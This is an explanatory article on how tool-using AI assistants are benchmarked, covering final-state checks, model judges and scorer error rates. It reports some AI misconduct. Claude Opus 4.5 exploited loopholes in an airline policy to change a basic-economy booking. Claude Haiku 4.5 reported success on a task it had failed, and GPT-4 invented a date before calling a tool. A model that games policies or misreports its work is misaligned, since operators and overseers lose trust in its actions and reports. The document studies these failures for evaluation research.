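A tool can affect an answer even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 questions. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly from memory. When the prompt offered a tool that was on the same topic but couldn't answer the question, they answered only 63.5% correctly.

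Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected.

A short instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. The same instruction reduced GPT-OSS 20B's rate of tool use on questions where it needed a tool from 94.4% to 72.4%.

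The tools in this study didn't fit the questions, but the result matters for measuring need because a run where the model has tools and doesn't call them isn't equivalent to a run without tools. Zeng and colleagues found a possible example with a tool that did fit. On easier mathematics problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% when it had a Python interpreter, though it made only about one call for every ten problems. The selection of problems may explain some of the drop, since "easier" meant that the model had done well on them without the tool.

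Wu and colleagues' set-up would miss this effect because, when a model decides not to search, their harness asks the question again in a prompt that doesn't mention the tool. Most assistants in real use always have their tool schemas in the prompt. A test of unnecessary calls should therefore keep the schemas in the prompt when the model is free to choose, include a separate run with no tools, and score the answers in both.

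### Whether to penalise an unneeded call

The case for a penalty is strongest in training. If training rewards only correct final answers, nothing discourages a call that might help slightly. Zeng and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-7B, whose tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem during such training. They then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. On three mathematics tests, the model trained this way used 1.7 rounds per problem instead of 5.1, and its average accuracy was only 1.1 points lower. A larger model also used far fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

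They also give a rule for when a call is worthwhile. In simplified form, a model should call a tool if

*P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > c / R*

where *c* is the extra cost of the call and *R* is the value of a correct answer. The scores for the 500 names and terms aren't exactly probabilities, but they give a rough idea of the scale. Search raised GPT-OSS-120B's average by 0.15, so always searching pays off if a correct answer is worth more than about seven times the cost of a search. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.01, so a correct answer would have to be worth about a hundred times the cost. The right penalty therefore depends on the model and on what the answer is for.

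Another approach is to measure how much computation a model uses per correct answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) adds up the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 tokens for each search, then divides the total by the number of correct responses. Half of the paper's questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, have no answer, and the correct response to these is to decline.

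On average across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%, and it doubled the number of tokens used per correct response from 382 to 765. Judged only by tokens per correct response, never searching looks better, even though searching gave more correct responses overall. The measure is more useful for finding where extra searches stop helping. With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while the number of tokens per correct response kept rising.

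A tool call can also be worthwhile when the model could have answered without it. Users can't easily check an answer from a model's memory, but they can open a page that a search found. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models with web search. In further comparisons, search did not make answers to ordinary chat requests worse and may have improved them. Models without search did much worse on questions that needed it.

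These votes may overstate the value of search, because people preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. A test that rewards a model for providing sources should check that those sources support the answer.

Facts can also change after a model learns them. A test with fixed data can't show the value of checking again, because the remembered answer is still correct. In the budget review example, checking the calendar again after one minute is wasteful, but after an hour a colleague may have moved the meeting, and checking again could prevent a mistake.

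A test author can take this into account by judging each extra call by its effects and by how old the information is:

| Extra call | Reasonable scoring |
|---|---|
| Reads the calendar again a minute later | Pass, but count the extra call |
| Reads a shared calendar again an hour later, before moving an event | Pass, with no penalty |
| Searches for Dana again although it already has `c_17` | Pass, but count the extra call |
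| Sends Dana the same message twice | Fail, because she gets a duplicate |

When unneeded calls only waste time or money, it is better to report their number alongside the pass rate than to combine the two into one score. A developer who pays for every search can then give these calls more weight than a developer whose assistant reads a local calendar for free.

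## Scoring the final state instead of the calls

A final-state check scores a run by the records it leaves behind, not by the calls the model made. The harness runs the calls in a simulated version of the service, with its own database. The scorer then compares that database with the one the test's author expected. Any sequence of calls that produces the right records passes, so the author doesn't have to list every valid sequence.

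The drawback of scoring the final state is that someone has to build the simulated service. Recorded results are enough for testing searches, but a calendar that replayed them would still show the call with Dana at 10:00 after the assistant had moved it.

### The Dana request as records

Suppose that two assistants handle the request to move the call with Dana and tell her. These are the records before and after each run:

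| Record | Before | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ev_203`, call with Dana | 10:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| `ev_204`, lunch | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| `ev_205`, budget review | 15:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| `ev_206`, call with Dana | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist | 13:00 |
| Messages to `c_17` | None | One, giving 13:00 | One, giving 13:00 |

In run B, the assistant mistakenly used `create_event` to add a new call with Dana at 13:00, then noticed the mistake and moved the original call to 13:00 as well. It has no tool for deleting events, so the calendar now shows both.

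A scorer that checked only `ev_203` and the sent messages would pass both runs. To catch the extra event, it has to compare all the records, including those that should have stayed the same. AppWorld, a test with 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, uses small programs to check for both task completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

### BFCL's check after every turn

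BFCL uses state checks for its multi-turn cases. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* describes two kinds of check. For requests that change something, the scorer compares the state of the simulated system, such as the contents of its folders, with the expected state at the end of each turn. For requests that only read data, it checks that the model made the smallest set of calls needed for the answer, and allows extra ones such as listing a folder twice. A turn ends when the model stops making valid calls, and the model fails if it takes more than 20 steps in one turn.

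Checking after each turn is stricter than checking once at the end. If the user asks the assistant to move the call and then, in a second message, to tell Dana, the assistant might do nothing after the first message and both tasks after the second. Its final records would be correct, but it would fail the check after the first turn.

BFCL's harder conversations have a missing tool, a missing argument or a lot of extra context. In a missing-tool version of the Dana case, the assistant might lack `update_event` and use `create_event` instead, which would leave an extra event in the calendar. In a missing-argument version, the user might write only "Move my call with Dana." The calendar should stay the same until the user gives a time. A state check after that turn would catch an assistant that guessed 13:00, even if the user later asked for 13:00.

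### τ-bench and its single correct outcome

In *τ-bench*, the model serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to follow a written policy. The tools enforce some of the rules by returning an error, for example if the model tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters.

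Yao and colleagues score each conversation in four steps:

1. The task's author records the calls that should change the database. For Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, this is a single call that returns the bottle.
2. The conversation runs until the simulated customer ends it.
3. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one. The result, *r_action*, is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.
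4. The scorer searches the assistant's messages for any required text, such as "54.04" and "41.64". The result, *r_output*, is 1 if all of it is there.

The final score is *r = r_action × r_output*, so the assistant has to get both parts right.

Scoring the final state only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If a customer's script didn't name a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each script with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote it until they found no more ambiguity. They ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times and checked every task that the model rarely or never solved.

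The Dana request would need changes to fit this design. "After lunch" allows several times, so the user would have to ask for 13:00. The message is harder to fix because an exact comparison would reject any wording that differs from the reference.

### τ²-bench and customers with their own tools

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the shop and the airline and added technical support for a phone company. Here the simulated customer has tools too. The assistant can change the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode, so the assistant has to explain what to do.

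A program builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check that it is gone, for example by turning airplane mode on, turning it off and checking that the phone is connected. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114. The program also confirms that the full solution repairs the phone and that a partial solution doesn't.

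A task's author can choose from several checks, including a database comparison, conditions on the final state, required information and required calls. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that in the shop and airline tasks, the assistant has to pass both the database comparison and the check for required information. The phone tasks use only conditions on the final state. These accept any repair that works, but they can miss side effects. An assistant that fixed the customer's mobile data but also moved them to a more expensive plan would pass unless a condition covered the plan.

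Barres and colleagues also ran the phone tasks without a customer, giving the assistant control of every tool. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher, so much of the difficulty seems to come from guiding another person.

### Milestones and minefields in ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) combines checks on records with checks on calls. It has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some also have minefields, which are events that must not happen.

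In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The assistant searches for the contact with the right arguments, either before or after turning on the service.
3. After both of these, the assistant calls `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database then contains a message to the right number, with roughly the expected text.

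The scorer gives each pairing of a turn and a milestone a similarity from 0 to 1. It then picks the set of pairings with the highest average similarity, considering only sets that keep the milestones in a valid order. This average, *M₊*, is the final score if the same measure for the minefields, *M₋*, is 0. Otherwise the score is 0, so a single minefield can reduce the score to 0 however many milestones were reached.

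Most minefields are for tasks that the assistant can't complete. In one such task, GPT-4 had a tool for calculating the time between two dates but no tool for finding the current date. It made up the current date and called the tool anyway, so it scored 0.

For the Dana request, milestones could require the message to come after the move, which a comparison of final records can't check. But milestones that name a call can bring back the problem of fixed references. If a milestone required a search for Dana, an assistant that already had `c_17` from earlier in the conversation would lose credit for not searching again. Minefields also catch only the mistakes their authors anticipated, and few would think to forbid a second call with Dana at 13:00.

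### Expected changes and ignored fields

The alternative is to treat every change as a mistake unless the test's author has allowed it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project manager Linear. The models use these services by writing short programs rather than making structured tool calls, but the scoring would work the same way for both.

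The scorer saves all the records before and after a run and works out which ones the run added, deleted or changed. It compares these differences with a list of assertions, each of which describes one expected change. Anything left over fails the run unless it affects only fields that the author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. For the Dana request, a simplified version of the list could look like this:

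```json
{
  "assertions": [
    {
      "diff_type": "changed",
      "entity": "events",
      "where": { "id": { "eq": "ev_203" } },
      "expected_changes": {
        "start": { "to": { "in": ["13:00", "13:30", "14:00", "14:30"] } }
      }
    },
    {
      "diff_type": "added",
      "entity": "messages",
      "where": { "contact_id": { "eq": "c_17" } },
      "expected_count": 1
    }
  ],
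  "ignore_fields": ["updated_at"]
}
```

Run A passes. Run B fails because no assertion covers `ev_206`. Pysklo and colleagues also give partial credit for each assertion that holds, but only if the run has no unexpected changes. Run B would therefore get 0 out of 2, while an assistant that moved the call but didn't tell Dana would get 1 out of 2.

The list allows several start times, which an exact comparison with one expected database can't do. But the list doesn't check whether the message gives the right time, because its assertions compare each field with fixed values and the correct text depends on the start time the assistant chose. A test author could write a small program for this check or have the user ask for a particular time.

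Some of the benchmark's published checks are also looser than the requests. One task asks for a new folder whose name includes the number of shared hubs the model finds in Box, but the scorer accepts any number. Another asks the model to move a file into a new subfolder, but the scorer checks only that the subfolder exists and that the file is no longer in its old location.

The method that Yao and colleagues published for *τ-bench* compares the entire database, so an unrelated change would fail the run. It also lets the assistant look things up in any order. This doesn't fit what Pysklo and colleagues write, that *τ-bench* doesn't check for unrelated changes, or what Lu and colleagues write, that it requires one fixed sequence of actions.

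Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 76% of the *Agent-Diff* tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 50% and Llama 4 Scout passed 29%. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to collect research files in a shared hub but used the wrong part of Box's API and got empty responses. It then reported success, but the run failed the state check because the hub didn't exist.

### What the records leave out

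The strength of a final-state check is that it accepts routes the author never considered. All three valid orders of the four calls in the Dana case produce the same records, and so does a run with an extra lookup. But some bad runs produce these records too, and some good ones don't:

| Run | Verdict from the records | Would a careful expert accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for Dana before reading the calendar | Pass | Yes |
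| Tells Dana the new time, then moves the call | Pass | No, because the move could still have failed |
| Moves the budget review by mistake, then moves it back | Pass | No, if the other attendees received notifications |
| Wrongly says that there is no time after lunch for the call | Pass, since nothing should change | No |
| Crashes before replying to the request to move the call to Thursday | Pass, since nothing should change | No |
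| Sends Dana a correct message with different wording from the reference | Fail, if the scorer compares text exactly | Yes |

A simulated service could record notifications and the time of every change, but test authors often leave these out. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant because the model can't see them. But the people at the budget review could see them, and might well be confused by two changes to the meeting.

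Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can also pass after breaking the shop's rules by returning an item before the customer has confirmed. The final database is the same whether or not the customer agreed.

Read-only requests don't change the database, so a test needs another way to check them. BFCL checks for the necessary calls, but a model can make the right call and misread the result. *τ-bench* checks for required text in the replies, which is closer to what the user needs but easy to satisfy by accident. An assistant that swapped the two amounts when replying to Mei Davis would still pass, because both numbers would be in the reply.

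An assistant that does nothing can also get a high score. Of the eight cases made earlier from the Dana intent, four require the records to stay the same. In a fifth, the one with two Danas, the assistant may leave everything unchanged while it asks which one to tell. A scorer that checked only the calendar and the sent messages would therefore pass a do-nothing assistant on five of the eight cases, or 62.5%. Running such an assistant through the whole test is an easy way to find out how many points can be earned by doing nothing.

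This matters most in tests where refusing is often correct. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to trick a bank's assistant into doing something unsafe, and success may mean refusing, passing the case to someone else or leaving a fraud control in place. An assistant that never responded would also keep the account safe, but it would be useless to honest customers.

The scorer can also fail a correct run because of a harmless difference. If the calendar stored an end time for each event, moving the call would change that field too, and the list of assertions above would fail every correct run. The test's author would have to add the end time to the expected changes or have the scorer ignore it. But a scorer that ignored the end time would pass an assistant that wrongly made the call three hours long.

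### A route that the test didn't expect

One airline task in *τ²-bench* is a harder case, in which people can reasonably disagree about whether the final state is right. A distressed customer wants to change flights booked in basic economy, the airline's cheapest class. The airline's policy doesn't allow such changes, so the expected outcome is a refusal.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model got around this restriction. The policy lets every passenger change cabin and lets those in higher cabins change their flights, so Claude upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. The test counted this as a failure, although Anthropic called the solution legitimate.

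Anthropic is more critical in the system card, its technical report on the same model. It says that the policy was meant to prevent this outcome, and that the model followed the policy's wording but not its intent. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped looking for one. Comparing databases can't show whether a real airline would welcome the upgrade fee or object to the workaround.

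The model found a second route, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one, and Anthropic lists this as a loophole too. Yet when Yao and colleagues introduced *τ-bench* in 2024, they gave the example of an airline customer who wanted to change a basic economy flight, where the right response was to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The details of the two bookings may explain the difference, but a model could easily struggle to infer the distinction from the policy.

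### Current scores and the room left

Anthropic corrected several faults in the airline tasks, including these loopholes, and in November 2025 published scores for both versions. These are the results for three of its models, in percent:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 88.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Airline, original | 70.1 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Airline, corrected | 87.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
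| Phone support | 98.2 | 98.0 | 71.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look equally good on the original airline tasks, but on the corrected ones they are more than ten points apart, and Sonnet 4.5 falls slightly behind the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic advises against using the original tasks to compare models.

Scores from other companies may not be comparable with these because Anthropic added instructions to help its models avoid known mistakes. In the phone tasks, it also changed the simulated customer's instructions so that the customer wouldn't end conversations incorrectly.

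The phone tasks leave models almost no room for improvement. In June 2025, the best model that Barres and colleagues tested on them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published results, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. At 99.3%, a model fails less than one of the 114 tasks per run on average.

The airline tasks seem to leave more room for improvement, but faulty tasks make it hard to say how much. Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents uses a cleaned version of the original airline test that omits 24 of the 50 tasks because of known problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% on it, according to the leaderboard's page on Google's models. Each of the 26 remaining tasks is worth almost four points.

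Sierra, the company behind these tests, has since made them harder. Barres reports on his website that in March 2026 Sierra released *τ³-bench*, which adds a set of tasks that require searching for information and another for voice assistants. Sierra also corrected many of the older tasks, so scores from before and after the release may differ for that reason alone.

In the new banking tasks, the assistant has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents before it acts. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% of these tasks in May 2026, and its chance of solving the same task four times in a row was 20.6%.

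Some laboratories no longer report *τ-bench* scores for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, doesn't include results for any version of the test, and neither does Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4. Both instead report AutomationBench, which tests how well models automate business workflows. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 51.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%.

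## Using a language model as the scorer

A program can compare two calendars, but it can't easily tell whether the message "Let's talk at one instead" gives Dana the right time. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's work, can usually tell.

Test authors use a language model as the scorer when they can't list every acceptable answer in advance. The right answer to a request for today's news or a share price changes from day to day, so a recorded answer soon goes out of date. If the user wants a written report, no list can cover every good version. A large catalogue of tools may also include several search engines that would all work, which leaves too many valid ways to complete the task to list them all.

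Some of these problems have simpler solutions than a language-model judge. A test can replay recorded results or ask only for facts that don't change, and a check of the final state accepts any sequence of tool calls that reaches it. A judge is hardest to replace when scoring free text.

### Writing key points and grading against them

*LiveMCPBench* has 95 everyday tasks, many of which depend on live data. Its default scorer works like this:

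1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the conditions and steps that the task explicitly states. The prompt tells the model not to add any others.
2. The judge receives the task, the key points, the assistant's final reply, the history of its tool calls and the descriptions of the tools.
3. The judge checks the run against each key point. It has to fail an assistant that took information from memory instead of from a tool.
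4. The judge writes down its reasoning and then a verdict, "success" or "failure".

One task asks for a PDF report on current trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese reading app, with a word cloud. The model's key points are the PDF format, the file name, the folder, the summary of trends and the word cloud. People also wrote key points for every task, and theirs for this one describe creating a Word document and converting it to a PDF. A strict judge could use those key points to fail an assistant that made the PDF directly. This may be one reason most judges in the study agreed with people more often when a model had written the key points.

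The recommended judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on 81.05% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs. The study's other scores imply that people marked 67 of the 95 runs as passes, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with them 70.5% of the time, only about 10.5 percentage points less. The scores also imply that DeepSeek-V3 passed 13 of the 28 runs that people failed, but failed only 5 of the 67 that people passed. The weakest judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with people 58.95% of the time, which is worse than passing every run. A majority vote of ten judges agreed with people 77.89% of the time, less often than DeepSeek-V3 alone, so voting is mainly useful when a tester doesn't know which judge to trust.

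In 45% of the disagreements over two Claude models, the assistant wrongly assumed that it had finished or had the information it needed, and the scorer accepted this. In one of these runs, the assistant created the required file without finding the information that belonged in it. The scorer reads the record of the run but doesn't inspect the files or other records that the run leaves behind.

Scores also depend on the judge. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, GPT-4.1's score fell from 38.95% to 27.37%, although the ranking of the twelve models barely changed. Even with the same set-up, Vaghasiya and colleagues got scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations.

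### Checking a reply against reference claims

*MCP-Atlas* doesn't leave the standard to a model. Its experts record the facts that a correct reply must contain, and the judge only decides whether the reply contains them. Bandi and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The judge receives one claim and the assistant's final reply.
2. It labels the claim fulfilled (1 point), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0).
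3. The scorer repeats this separately for every claim, so a task with five claims needs five judgments.
4. The average is the task's coverage, and the task passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

The task about advertising research has five claims, two about the paper and three about the tied campaigns. Scale AI, which runs the test, shows how two models did. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaigns, so it scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and failed with a coverage of 0.4. GPT-5 presented one campaign as the answer and mentioned the other two in a note at the end. The judge gave it full marks, which seems fair, since the user could see the tie.

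A reply that makes five claims can get one completely wrong and still pass the threshold with a score of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-5.5's pass rate falls from 75.3% to 56.4%, and Muse Spark's falls from 82.2% to 71.2%. The stricter pass rate is more useful to a developer whose users act on every detail.

The judge's prompt also allows the judge to accept any number within 5% of the one in the claim. This is sensible for a population estimate, but the rule, applied literally, would also accept 2022 in place of 2017. The prompt tells the judge to consider how much precision the subject needs, but it would be safer to explicitly exclude dates and identifiers from the 5% rule.

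Models have improved since the paper's results. These were some of the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard in late October 2026:

| Model | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | ±2.40 |

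The first five share first place under Scale AI's ranking rule because their margins of error overlap with Muse Spark 1.1's. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

These margins don't include the effect of the judge. Bandi and colleagues scored 20 earlier models with three judges, and each model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, their main judge, gave the highest pass rates on average, and GPT-5.4 gave the lowest. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini as the judge but fifth with Claude Opus 4.6, so the Claude judge evidently didn't favour its own company's newer model. The top five models on the current leaderboard are only 3.9 points apart, so another judge might well rank them differently.

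### What the final reply leaves out

The *MCP-Atlas* judge receives only the final reply, so an assistant gets full credit for the right facts however it found them. But the judge can't check which tool calls the assistant made, or whether it made any.

Suppose the claims for the Dana request were "The call is now at 13:00" and "Dana knows the new time". The reply "I've moved your call to 13:00 and told Dana" would satisfy both, even if the assistant had made no tool calls, had also moved the budget review, or had sent Dana the same message three times.

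The risk is smaller for the questions in *MCP-Atlas*, which mostly ask for facts that a model is unlikely to know from memory. A lucky guess or a correct figure from an unreliable source can still pass. A run can also fail after flawless tool calls because the reply leaves out a fact. Failing it is reasonable if the user needed that fact, but the failure is weak evidence about the model's tool use.

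For requests that change something, a program should check the records, and a judge should assess only the wording. Vaghasiya and colleagues designed their own test, Tool-Veritas, this way. Its judge assesses qualities such as clear communication and can't overrule a failed check of the records. For the Dana request, a program would check the calendar and the number of messages, and the judge would check that the message gives the same time as the updated calendar.

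### Correct values that the judge can't see

A judge can also check the calls themselves, but it may not see everything the assistant saw, because harnesses often shorten long tool results. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how judges score correct arguments when their input doesn't show where those arguments came from.

Seven judges each scored one argument at a time. CLM and Jev are specialised models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are ordinary language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and their score is the probability they assign to "Yes" when asked if the argument's value is correct.

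The arguments came from three datasets. FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one that a real model made. The researchers also took correct and wrong calls from runs of ComplexFuncBench, the travel-booking test with long chains of calls. FinTrace has correct calls for financial questions, and the researchers made wrong versions by changing a company's stock symbol, a date or a reporting period.

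For the two multi-step datasets, each judge saw only the most recent steps and the first 1,000 characters of each result. A correct value counts as visible if it appears in the request or in the calls and results the judge saw. Otherwise, it may come from text the harness removed, a change of format, a default or an inference.

The judges use very different scales. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B accepted 80% of the correct arguments at a threshold of 0.002, while CLM did so at 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore chose a threshold *τ* for each judge and dataset that accepts exactly 80% of all correct arguments. If *A(p)* is the share of correct values from source *p* that the judge accepts at this threshold, the "derivation gap" is

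*Gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p)*

For example, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.57% of the correct visible values on FC-RewardBench but only 50.54% of the correct defaults, a gap of 36.03 points. The table shows this gap for defaults and, for the other two datasets, the gap for all values that weren't visible:

| Judge | FC-RewardBench, defaults | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.93 | 30.76 | 25.95 |
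| Jev | 20.26 | 22.67 | 27.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.26 | 34.71 | 23.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.40 | 33.30 | 24.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.03 | 25.99 | 29.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.00 | 23.95 | 23.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.51 | 36.13 | 30.68 |

On ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, the gap ranges from 22.67 to 36.13 points. Missing text can't be the only cause, since no text is missing from FC-RewardBench and the judge can read each default in the schema. In the Dana case, such a judge might reject `duration_min=30` because the user never mentioned a duration.

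On FinTrace, only 45% of the values with no matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones. Judges therefore had good reason to be more suspicious of values they couldn't see, which may explain part of the gap in how they treated the two groups. But on FC-RewardBench, defaults were correct about as often as visible values (77% and 75%), so accuracy didn't justify the extra suspicion there.

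### Hiding the source of the right value

If a judge only lacked information, it should be unsure about every value. Ma and colleagues tested this by changing 257 requests from FC-RewardBench. They moved one value from each request into the result of an invented earlier call, which listed eight saved items. The request then identified the right item by a detail unique to it.

Each case has two versions. In one, the right item is second on the list, where the judge can see it. In the other, it is last, past the 1,000-character limit. The first item is always wrong and always visible.

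Ma and colleagues used AUROC, given here in percent, to measure how well the judges told correct values from wrong ones. The four judges in this test scored 91.89 to 99.88 when the correct value was visible, but 39.80 to 49.03 when it was hidden, no better than the 50 expected from guessing. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the visible wrong one, AUROC was 26.71 to 39.88, so the judges usually preferred the wrong value they could see.

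The same could happen with a busy calendar. If the harness cut off the `list_events` result before the entry for the call with Dana, a judge might score the ID of a visible dentist appointment higher than `ev_203`.

When the three judges that could read the full history were given it, their scores on this test recovered to at least 98.39. But on ComplexFuncBench, the full history didn't help any of the three with values that match no text, and Qwen3-8B's AUROC on those values fell by 13.83 points.

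Another solution, searching the history for the proposed value and showing the judge the passages that contain it, can make a wrong value look well supported. Of 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the removed text, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 after seeing such passages. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest judge, accepted only two.

### Working out the value first

Ma and colleagues' own remedy, DeRef (short for "derived reference"), has a second model work out the right value before the judge scores the proposed one:

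1. The second model reads the full history and the tool's schema, but not the proposed value.
2. For each argument, it writes down the expected value and its source in at most three sentences, or says that the context doesn't determine the value.
3. The harness adds this text to the judge's usual shortened input, and the judge scores the proposed value as before.

For the Dana request, the text might say that `event_id` should be `ev_203`, because `list_events` returned that identifier for the call with Dana.

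On the test with the hidden item, this raised the four judges' AUROC to between 98.40 and 99.59. The full history worked about as well there, so the main datasets are a better test of whether the extra model is worthwhile. DeRef improved all four judges on all three datasets, by 1.44 to 22.14 points. On ComplexFuncBench, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 78.92 to 95.09. Giving Qwen the full history without a written reference raised its score to only 85.45, and letting it reason over that history raised the score to 90.27.

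The gap got smaller but didn't close. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap for ComplexFuncBench values in removed text fell from 57.08 to 26.21 points. But on FinTrace, the gap for values with no matching text didn't shrink for three of the four judges.

Hiding the proposed value from the second model reduces the risk that it will just agree with it. On ComplexFuncBench, the second model gave the same wrong value as the expected one for 6.61% of the wrong arguments when it could see the proposed value, and for 1.10% when it couldn't. Showing the value still raised the average AUROC on that dataset by 2.68 points, but it lowered the averages on the other two datasets.

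The largest judges in the study have 27 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to the much larger models that score tests like *MCP-Atlas*.

### The cost of a written reference

The extra model is much slower than the judge. On one GPU, Qwen3.8-27B took an average of 7.27 seconds to write a reference for an argument in ComplexFuncBench and 0.12 seconds to score a value. Correct calls in that dataset have almost five arguments on average, so checking a call before it runs could delay it by about half a minute if the model wrote the references one after another.

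The delay matters less in a test, where the model can write many references at once. Running all 1,442 ComplexFuncBench prompts in batches took about 138 seconds of GPU time. A reference doesn't depend on the proposed value, so a tester can also reuse it for every model that reaches the same point with the same history.

### When the reference is wrong

Judges also follow a reference when it is wrong. In references that named the correct value, Ma and colleagues replaced that value with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15.36 to 57.07 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20.38 to 57.79 points.

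In one case, a user asks for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon". The original reference gives 17:00 and quotes those words. When the researchers changed only the time in the reference to 15:00, all four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, although the quotation still showed that 17:00 was correct. The researchers picked this example from the few cases in which every judge reversed both verdicts, so it shows the effect at its strongest.

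Even an accurate reference can cause false fails if it names only one of several good values. For "after lunch", the second model might write that `start` should be 13:00, and the judge might reject 13:30. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem but can't measure it with their datasets, which accept only one value for each argument. A test author can reduce the problem by asking the second model for every value that would satisfy the request, or by giving the judge the range from the test case's own reference answer.

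An assistant that checks its calls before running them has no such answer to rely on. A misleading tool result could also cause the second model to write a wrong reference, which the judge would probably follow. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that a person, or a check that doesn't rely on the judge, still review high-stakes calls.

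## How often scorers are wrong and how much scores vary

Programs and model judges both give wrong verdicts. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs from four well-known tests. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Test | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
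| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The first and third tests rely mainly on programs and the other two on model judges, so neither method was clearly more reliable. With so few runs per test, chance could easily explain the gap between τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, but not the gap between τ²-bench and LiveMCPBench.

The 30.5% figure for *LiveMCPBench* comes from the audit's default scorer, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge instead of the stronger model that *LiveMCPBench* recommends. With the recommended judge, the disagreement rate on Claude Sonnet 4's runs was about 19%.

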